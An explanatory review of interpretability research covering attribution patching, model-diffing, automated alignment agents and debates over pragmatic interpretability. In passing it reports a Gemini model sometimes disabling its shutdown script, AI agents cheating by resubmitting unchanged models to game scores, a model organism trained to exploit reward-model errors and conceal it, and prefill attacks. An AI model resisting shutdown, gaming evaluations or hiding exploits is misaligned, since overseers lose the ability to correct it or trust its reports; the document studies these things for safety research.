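Suppose a model's score for the answer "Paris" is $a^2 + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of components A and B. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 4, so the score is 9 + 8 = 17. On a prompt about the Colosseum, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 3. Patching A's Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run gives 1 + 8 = 9, a fall of 8. Patching B's instead gives 9 + 6 = 15, a fall of 2, so the researcher would study A first.

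The ranking depends on the choice of prompts. Both of these prompts ask for a city, so a component that represents "the answer is a city" may have the same activation in each. Patching it would then change nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

Each patch also requires running the model again, which could mean billions of runs for one pair of prompts in Chinchilla. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient, which shows how the score responds to very small changes in each activation:

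$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

For A, the gradient is $2a = 6$ and the activation changes by −2, so the estimate is −12, but the true effect is −8. For B, the gradient is always 2 and the activation changes by −1, so the estimate of −2 is exactly right. The estimates rank A and B correctly, although A's is 50% too large. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, give an estimate for every component. Kramár and colleagues then test the highest-ranked components with real patches. This catches components whose effects were overestimated, but it misses important ones that were ranked too low to be tested.

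Such misses happen where a small change in an activation has almost no effect but a large change has a substantial one. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them a share of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. On $x$, $s$ is 7 and the share is 99.9%. Patching in the value from $x'$, which is −3, cuts the share to 4.7%, a fall of 95 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 7, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.9 points. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. They greatly reduced the number by calculating the change in attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

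Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction that also takes into account how the gradient itself changes:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{corrected}} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\delta$ is the change in the activation, and $H$ contains the second derivatives. For A, $H$ is 2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2 × (−2) = 4 and the estimate becomes −8, which is exact because the score contains no power higher than $a^2$. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, and a higher score means the original estimate is less reliable. For A, it is 4/12, or 0.33. When it is around 1, the original estimate may be badly wrong or even have the wrong sign.

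The attention head scores about 5, so a researcher would know not to trust the estimate for it. A single correction raises the predicted fall from 0.9 to only 5.5 points, while the true fall is 95. Zhang and Wang also split large changes into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, the predicted fall is 99 points.

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of it to score all components at once. But Zhang and Wang put the GPU time for integrated gradients, as they apply it, at about 25 days per task on models of this size. They recommend screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those that the reliability score flags.

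They also show that the error mostly arises in the layers after the component. A correction based on the component's own curvature had an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

How accurate a ranking needs to be depends on how researchers use it. *Weight Patching* (2026) tests a gradient approximation of a related method that patches weights instead of activations. The approximation cut the time from hundreds or thousands of seconds to a few seconds, and about 13 of its top 20 attention heads were also in the exact method's top 20. That is good enough for deciding what to test next, but someone who studied only the approximation's top 20 would miss about seven of the heads the exact method ranked highest.

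### When components cover for each other

Even exact patching can miss important components. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is the larger of two components' activations, both of which are 5 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$. Patching either component alone leaves the score at 5, but patching both reduces it to 0. A researcher who patches components one at a time would therefore rank these two last, even though together they determine the score.

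Testing pairs would reveal this, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Zhang and Wang, whose corrections cover components patched one at a time, note that the number of calculations needed to measure interactions grows with the square of the number of components.

Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components to estimate how large an effect they could have missed. They designed this check for single components, but it should help with backups too, because a random half of the components includes both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time.

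Later parts of a model can also counteract an earlier one. Suppose a component raises a score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the predicted total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues examined three important components that attribution patching had missed. In two of them, the direct effect was more than 5 times and more than 12 times the total effect, respectively, so the rest of the network was cancelling most of the direct effect.

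To find such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that does the cancelling exposes the direct effect. This requires an extra backward pass for each layer, but still takes far less computation than patching every component.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who doesn't know what a round of training may have broken can compare the model before and after it and start with whatever changed. Suppose that, on the same set of conversations, the average activation of a feature for Python code stays at 0.20 while that of a feature for flattery rises from 0.02 to 0.15. The developer would look at the flattery feature first, even though it's still less active than the Python one.

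If none of 10 million features had really changed, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 500,000 of them by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it to 5 in a billion, which removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses small real changes.

*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* applies this approach to a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw. It attributes features associated with concealment to one stage, red-team training. This narrows the search but doesn't show what the features do. To find out whether the model was reasoning about who was grading it, the author had to run a separate test, sometimes telling the model that a reward model, the automated grader used in training, preferred a certain kind of answer, and sometimes that another evaluator did.

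Developers also need a tool that is equally accurate on both versions, or they may mistake a difference in the tool's accuracy for a change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their natural language autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, but the researchers haven't studied this carefully.

The result of a comparison also depends on which version of the model it starts from. The model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AI agents investigated is also a model organism, which other researchers had trained in two stages. In the first, it read invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 errors common to all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. In the second, it learned to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. Comparing the model before and after the second stage would reveal the new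 behaviour, but the model had already learned about the errors in the first stage.

The agents had a similar blind spot. When they could search all of the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed the flaw originated there. Agents that could search only the earlier data did better. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

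### Filtering for what is new and what is useful

A comparison can still leave thousands of candidates, so researchers need to filter them. Schut and colleagues kept only the AlphaZero concepts that were teachable and new, about 1.7% of the total. Filtering for novelty is sensible when the goal is to expand human understanding, but it is a poor way to find dangerous flaws because it would discard those people already understand, such as flattery and deceit. Developers looking for flaws need the candidates that would help them decide what to do with the model.

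Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measured how many sparse autoencoder features an auditor needed to work out which of two small models had produced a piece of text. They had trained one model on data that included toxic comments and the other on data that didn't. They calculated that an ideal auditor who saw only the three most important features would get about 96% of the possible improvement, and that the fourth and fifth features added almost nothing.

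Actual performance was much worse. Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of human auditors. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three and 4 points with five. So a filter can keep the right features and still help little if the reader can't use them. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a claim more seriously when it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Their autoencoders produce many false claims, but repeated ones are more likely to be true. This filter favours persistent themes and could discard something that the model represents at only one token.

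### Letting AI systems make the first pass

AI agents can read far more feature descriptions than people can, but they also have to choose what to examine. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this makes it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

To test for unspoken evaluation awareness, they therefore sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the explanations showed less evidence of awareness than the model's own text. The model had sometimes written that it suspected a test, but only in a short passage of a response thousands of tokens long, and the sample apparently missed that passage.

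Agents can also help design the tools. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly rewrite programs that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers scored each program on accuracy and on readability, which they tested by checking whether a language model could predict the program's behaviour from a printed description. One program was almost as accurate as TabPFN, the most accurate existing method they tested, and passed 71% of the readability tests, compared with TabPFN's 17%. Data-analysis agents scored between 8% and 73% higher when they had access to the best programs.

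These programs make predictions from tables of data, so the results may not carry over to the internals of language models. Singh and colleagues also designed the descriptions for agents to use, so a tool of this kind could make automated searches more effective without helping people understand what the agents found.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most extensive recent test of automated alignment research. It used teams of AI agents to retrain models with known faults, without searching through the models' internals. The test covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

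For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 shared a survey of the literature and worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its proposed method in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks.

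Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these measurements into one score using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.05} = 20\%$. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

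For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the fault in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool for provoking misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. But the participants couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would favour the agents. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

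In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Developers may therefore not need an expert to decide which approach to try first, or which part of the model to study, when a benchmark already measures the fault. They can have agents try many remedies and keep the ones that work. Earlier research on model internals still helped in at least one case. The agents combined further training with edits to the direction in the model that represents refusal to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

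In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, so the gap may be larger on failures the audit didn't cover.

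A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could be a bigger problem.

### The bias towards what is easy to measure

These agents need a benchmark to optimize, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Activation patching has a similar limitation, since it needs a number that changes when the behaviour does. Researchers can easily measure a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", but it's much harder to measure whether a model slowly misleads someone over a long conversation. If they begin with whatever has a good measure, they may learn about simple preferences before they learn how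 models mislead people.

Agents also tend to follow the existing literature. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues tried to counter this by accepting only methods that a language model judged novel enough. On their scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

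*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Choosing what to study seems especially vulnerable to such errors, because researchers rarely find out what they would have discovered by studying something else.

Studying some features at random would help researchers check a ranking. If a feature ranked near the bottom turns out to matter, the ranking has a problem. Studying 300 random features at a minute each would take only five hours. But even if none of them is dangerous, at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of all features could still be, or 100,000 of the original 10 million.

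### An autoencoder on the wrong layer

Researchers can also choose the right model, behaviour and tool but apply the tool at the wrong depth in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders at two depths in the model organism that exploited errors in reward models. The explanations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model errors and sometimes named the invented Oxford study. Those from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so someone who read only these would not have learned what caused the biases.

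Two-thirds of the way through was an ordinary choice, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that depth for the autoencoders they evaluated on three other Claude models. They used the earlier layer for the model organism because previous researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias there. A developer checking a new model for an unknown flaw wouldn't have a finding like that to guide the choice of layer.

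They may have had the same problem with the rhyming couplet. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they used the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. Replacing the activation there with one rebuilt from an edited explanation consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse". The same replacement didn't work on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the planning may have had its main effect at a different layer from the one they used, that it may have been spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may not have rebuilt the activation accurately enough.

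Studying every layer would take a lot of compute. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B by reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 24 GPU-days. At that rate, training one for each of 60 layers would take 1,440 GPU-days. Developers who know what they're looking for could first train a probe at every layer, which takes little compute, and then train an autoencoder at the layer where the probe works best. If they don't know, it seems safer to train autoencoders at a few well-spaced layers than to rely on one. Either way, finding nothing at a single layer is weak evidence that a model has no flaw.

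### What is a study worth?

Researchers with several possible studies can ask how much each would improve a decision. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman argues that calls for practical interpretability research are too vague unless researchers specify the decision. That means stating what might be true, what the decision-maker can do, what information is available and how to score each outcome.

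Guo and colleagues then define the value of information as the improvement that the best possible decision-maker would get from it:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $a$ is an action, $v$ is the study's finding, and $u$ measures how good the outcome is. The first term is the average outcome if the decision-maker takes the best action after seeing the finding. The second is the average outcome if the decision-maker chooses the best action without it.

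Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Deploying a flawed model causes a loss of 100, while delaying causes a loss of 5 and fixes any flaw. Without a study, the expected loss from deploying is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the developer should delay and accept the loss of 5. The table shows how this changes with studies that never report a flaw in a sound model.

| Study | Chance that it reports a flaw | Best action if it reports none | Average cost | Value |
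|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | – | Delay | 5 | – |
| Catches every flaw | 10% | Deploy | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Catches 70% of flaws | 7% | Deploy | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Catches 50% of flaws | 5% | Delay | 5 | 0 |

With a perfect detector, the developer delays only in the 10% of cases where there is a flaw, for an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With a detector that catches 70% of flaws, the developer delays 7% of the time, for an average loss of 0.35, but also releases a flawed model 3% of the time, which adds an average loss of 3.

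The detector that catches half of all flaws is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. When it reports no flaw, the probability of one is still 5/95, or about 5.3%. The average loss from deploying would then be 5.3, so the developer should delay deployment whatever the study finds. In this example, even a free study has to catch more than about 53% of flaws to be worth anything.

False alarms matter less here than missed flaws. A detector that catches every flaw but also flags 20% of sound models causes a delay 28% of the time, for an average loss of 1.4. Its value is 3.6, more than twice that of the detector that misses 30% of flaws but raises no false alarms.

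The value of a study also depends on which other studies the developer does. Suppose each flaw is equally likely to be visible at either of two layers, but never at both. An autoencoder on either layer alone catches half of all flaws, so it's worth nothing, and a developer who valued the two studies separately would reject both. Together, the autoencoders catch every flaw and are worth 4.5, minus the cost of training them.

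The results are sensitive to the estimated probability of a flaw. If it is 4%, deploying without a study has an average loss of 4, less than delaying. The detector that catches half of all flaws now reduces the average loss to 2.1, so its value rises from zero to 1.9. A developer who isn't sure whether the probability is 4% or 10% should therefore calculate the value for both.

These values are upper limits, because people don't always make the best use of information. Hullman points out that an explanation calculated from a model and its inputs can't contain more information than they do, so the best possible performance depends on the task and not on the method of explanation. People may still do better with an explanation, because it can draw their attention to information they would otherwise miss.

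That improvement may not come from the explanation's content, though. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people had to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps people read highlighted reviews more carefully. That is another reason to test real explanations against false ones that look just as informative.

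The calculation works best for a study that answers an existing question. The value of exploratory work is hard to estimate in advance because the work can change the question. For example, Anthropic's researchers began to suspect half-translated training data only after reading the autoencoder's explanations of Opus 4.6's Russian replies, so they couldn't have assigned that cause a probability beforehand.

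Hullman accepts that letting curiosity lead has been productive in many ways, and that researchers still have to choose which decision problem to study. A sensible compromise might be to use the calculation for studies that could change a particular decision, and to set aside some time for reading a model's internals without a set question. How much time is mostly a matter of judgement, but a laboratory could record how often this reading led it to change a model or run a new test. After a few years, it would have a rough idea of whether to do more.

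## Should the field aim at scientific understanding or at practical results?

The purpose of interpretability partly determines how much time researchers should spend examining a model's internals without a set question. The issue came up in July 2025 at the workshop on actionable interpretability where Kim gave the opening talk. During the closing panel, someone asked how the field could interest outsiders, who often think interpretability isn't very useful. One panellist replied, half joking, that the field didn't need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in the scientific understanding it promises could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and every panellist then admitted that the issue was more complicated.

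The attendee who described this exchange works on generalised additive models, the kind that revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. This attendee thinks older interpretability methods rarely lead to action because too few experts in other subjects are involved. A curve that shows asthma lowering a patient's risk would alarm only someone who knows medicine. Eric Wong, the last invited speaker, had worked with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare on projects including simulations of the universe and videos of gallbladder surgery. Other researchers could reuse his results on those tasks, but they would need new experts to find new uses.

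This seems right for medicine and astronomy, where an interpretability researcher often can't tell a discovery from an error. It matters less for faults such as flattery, which most users can recognize. It also isn't a reason to choose practical results over scientific understanding, since Schut and colleagues needed grandmasters to test their chess concepts just as much as Caruana and colleagues needed doctors.

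### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the computations inside a network. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says the branch grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He summarizes Nanda as warning that the most ambitious vision for it is "probably dead".

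Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team works towards practical results. Its main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. Researchers choose a goal that would help, which they call a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They usually can't study this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure now, such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model.

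A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to their goal. Suppose they want to detect strategic deception and build a lie detector that catches a model when it writes "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test of such admissions and still miss every model that lies without announcing it. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from what they care about.

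Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one that the team recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. A researcher can also predict that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, then make the change to see if it does.

The team tries simple methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. It was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, but it could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When they wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

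That took much less work than studying the activations of a model as large as Gemini. But it is weaker evidence that the model was merely confused, since a model with a goal of self-preservation might also obey a firmer instruction. Google DeepMind adds that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

Google DeepMind still allows curiosity-driven projects but limits how long they can run without a result. Researchers set a period in advance, ideally about two weeks, and stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the project at most once before moving on.

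Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness, works more freely. According to Google DeepMind, the team's researchers pick an interesting question and try all sorts of experiments until they understand what is going on. They use objective tasks as a final check but don't find them very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind considers them unusually successful at this and expects many other researchers to need stricter limits. Still, Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic research, the steering experiment, came from a team that relies on curiosity more than the new rules would allow.

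The team also advises people to explore capable current models, because toy networks and model organisms may have quirks that don't generalize. One commenter on the post disagreed, giving the example of prefill attacks, in which researchers make a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. The commenter argued that this may work today because current models don't check for it, but that more capable models could recognize it. Researchers could test this now by training a model organism to know about prefill attacks, whereas results from an ordinary current model might be too reassuring.

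### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The team bases much of its argument for proxy tasks on what it regards as its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. New designs did better on this measure, but the researchers didn't know how much the improvement mattered.

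Suppose one autoencoder recovers 90% of the information in an activation and a new design recovers 95%. For a researcher trying to detect when the model is lying, the new design helps only if the extra 5% includes information about lying. It doesn't help if the first autoencoder already recovered that information or if both miss it. The scores alone don't show which of these is the case.

Google DeepMind says it learned far more by using autoencoders for particular tasks. Its researchers expected probes built from a few readable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning. But they helped researchers find things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but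 that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. It then made this research a lower priority.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem with natural language autoencoders, whose explanations got worse late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

But researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a practical task. Sparse autoencoders did badly at steering in AxBench until Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled the features better. A poor result may mean that a method doesn't work or that nobody has learned to use it properly yet. With only two weeks to find out, researchers could easily abandon a good method.

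### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a researcher whom others call Richard objected to choosing research by its expected impact, especially impact within ten years. He argued that this steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, certainly not before he invented it.

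Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should generally favour them. Richard then clarified that he wanted more science-like work on making models safe, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize in advance. He added that mechanistic interpretability is one of only two parts of AI safety research that seem robustly good to him, which may be why he minds it becoming more like engineering.

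Another objection in the thread was that curiosity also drove the AI progress that created these risks. Richard answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that with the rise of deep learning the field set that goal aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. He conceded that it is easy to make history fit a theory like this in hindsight.

The Google DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team suspects that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that an additional researcher would therefore do more good working on a practical problem.

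Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to the post by comparing interpretability today to Venetian glassmaking during its transformation in the 17th century. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives several examples of fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until recently.

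These examples show that research without a plan can produce enormously valuable results, but not how often it does. For every Newton, hundreds of people may have followed their curiosity and found nothing, and they don't appear on such lists. To compare the two approaches, we would need to know what happened to everyone who tried each one.

The examples are also compatible with testing ideas. Astronomers could check the predictions of Newton's mechanics, and Google DeepMind would accept a correct prediction about a model as evidence that an insight is real. It is harder to decide how long to wait for such a prediction. Darwin worked on natural selection for about twenty years before he published it. He could have passed a check every two weeks if he only had to show that he was still learning something, but probably not if he needed a proxy task. Google DeepMind says researchers can decide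 to continue if they have ideas or see signs of progress, so its limit is less strict than it first sounds.

### Do other people use interpretability research?

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide actions toward some goal outside the field, and they would judge research partly by this standard. An action counts only if someone wouldn't have taken it without the findings. If a developer uses a steering vector to shorten a model's answers but could have got the same result with a prompt, the vector has contributed very little.

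They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. The claim "This could help safety research" is vague and untested, whereas a paper that edits a model and measures the result can score highly on both criteria. According to their companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), most existing work scores low on both.

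The evidence they ask for depends on who is going to act:

| Purpose | What researchers should show |
|---|---|
| Changing a model | The method beats prompting or fine-tuning, has the predicted effect, leaves other abilities alone and works on other models |
| Helping people use a model | People make better decisions, can understand the explanation and get similar explanations when the input changes slightly |
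| Shaping policy and future models | Regulators and safety teams can use the method to do things like audit models, at a lower cost than blunt measures such as pausing deployment |

These standards are demanding, and neither the steering methods in AxBench nor the concept bottlenecks that Bogani and colleagues tested clearly met them.

As evidence that the field has a problem, Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for a change in training, architecture or evaluation. Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to the 2025 workshop had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

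The second figure is hard to interpret because it covers submissions to a workshop about practical use, which probably weren't typical of the field, and a paper counted if even one reviewer complained. The citation analysis is better evidence, but it could miss slow or indirect effects. For example, the discovery of the induction head, a mechanism that transformers (the usual type of language model) use to learn from examples in a prompt, was basic research. Orgad and colleagues say it later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. A citation analysis done soon after the discovery would have missed that influence.

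Orgad and colleagues agree with Bau that such research is valuable and don't ask for an immediate application from every paper. They blame the shortage of practical work partly on incentives, since reviewers accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Outsiders also find the tools hard to use, and most methods require a model's weights, but companies keep the weights of many of the most powerful models private.

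Their standard doesn't favour constraining models over expanding human understanding. They count Schut and colleagues' chess study among the precise and well-tested examples because grandmasters could learn from its concepts. That seems generous for a study with four players and no control group, but including it shows that teaching people can count as a practical result.

An undated forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to treating usefulness as understanding. It gives the example of activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The answers may be useful, but they don't obviously explain a mechanism, and they might describe thoughts the other model never had. The post suggests that researchers should say whether they are trying to understand the machine or to improve a score. This is a fair request for honesty, but a score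 can measure understanding when the task is to predict something that only a correct explanation would reveal.

### Is a complete explanation possible?

Partial understanding is enough to find some faults, but not to show that a model has none. Regulators may want that assurance. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. This is a strong reason to want a complete or nearly complete explanation, if researchers can get one.

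Google DeepMind doubts that researchers can soon fully explain how a network works. A network's concepts seem to overlap within and across layers, and its components can compensate for one another. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an explanation of how one word leads to the next covers only a small part of what they do. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing. Models designed to be readable, such as the sparse ones that Gao and colleagues trained, are still far too expensive to compete with the best ordinary models.

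The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have succeeded mostly with the clear structure and have made little progress on the rest. If this is right, they may be able to explain the main reasons for a model's behaviour but never rule out rare exceptions.

A commenter on the post who appears to be the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He called the outcome entirely foreseeable and suggested that the field had been too ready to follow admired researchers. Google DeepMind's disappointment fits his prediction. But even if researchers followed the wrong people, that would explain only why they persisted, and other methods could still achieve the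 goal.

Potts describes a more general argument for doubt. As a system becomes more complex, so does a faithful explanation of it, until people can't use the explanation. An explanation that covered everything a large language model had learned would be too long for anyone to read.

Potts replies that biologists aren't discouraged, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can run experiments on a network that biologists could never run on a brain, such as rerunning the same computation with one number changed. But biologists explain parts of an animal well enough to answer particular questions, without trying to write down everything that happens in it. That is closer to Google DeepMind's new aim than to its old one.

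Perhaps an explanation should count as complete even if no one person can hold all of it in mind. Nobody knows every detail of a modern airliner, but people can look up what most parts do and how they might fail. Researchers could aim for a similar catalogue of a model's parts, although they would still have to show that it left out nothing dangerous.

Potts also answers the claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI. He points to a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus examined an image classifier with a new method and used what they learned to build a better classifier. He also cites the redesign of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped models read much longer texts. His case is easier to make because he counts any careful study of how networks learn as interpretability, including informal analysis by engineers who may not consider themselves part of the field. His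 examples are good evidence that analysis helps, but weaker evidence for the methods most interpretability researchers use.

Potts concedes the most on safety. People noticed ChatGPT's excessive flattery from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used its internals. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 suggest that adversarial testing was already beginning to fail later that year, because the model so often recognized that it was being tested.

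### Would people fall behind without it?

Everyone quoted so far could agree that understanding is useful because it leads to better models. Kim and colleagues also want it because language models may come to use concepts that people don't have. Unless people learn some of these concepts, they argue, people will fall further and further behind the systems they rely on.

Suppose an AI system gives a hospital 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right, while doctors alone would be right 800 times. If the doctors can't tell which 50 recommendations are wrong, they do best to accept them all, so their power to overrule the system has no effect. If they learn enough of the system's concepts to correct 25 of the mistakes, while wrongly overruling 10 good recommendations, the hospital makes 950 + 25 − 10 = 965 correct decisions. The improvement is small, but the doctors now have a reason to disagree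 with the system sometimes, and they are more likely to notice if its advice gets worse.

This would matter even more in politics or business, where people also have to decide what they want a system to achieve. A minister who can't follow the reasons for an economic plan can still sign it, but can't tell whether it trades away something that voters care about. If this happened repeatedly, people could formally remain in charge while gradually losing influence.

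Understanding doesn't guarantee influence, though. Doctors might understand a system well and still accept everything it recommends because they have two minutes per patient or because the hospital punishes them for disagreeing. A small group of experts might learn the new concepts while everyone else becomes more dependent on the experts and the machines. Laws about who must approve a decision, and enough time to consider it, could protect people more than another interpretability method would.

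Teaching may also be too slow. The grandmasters studied only three or four concepts each, and a developer can replace a model within months. People could instead have one AI system check another, but they would then need a way to judge the checking system. Kim and colleagues' argument therefore seems strongest for concepts that stay useful across many models, such as a new sign of disease, and for people with the authority to act on them.

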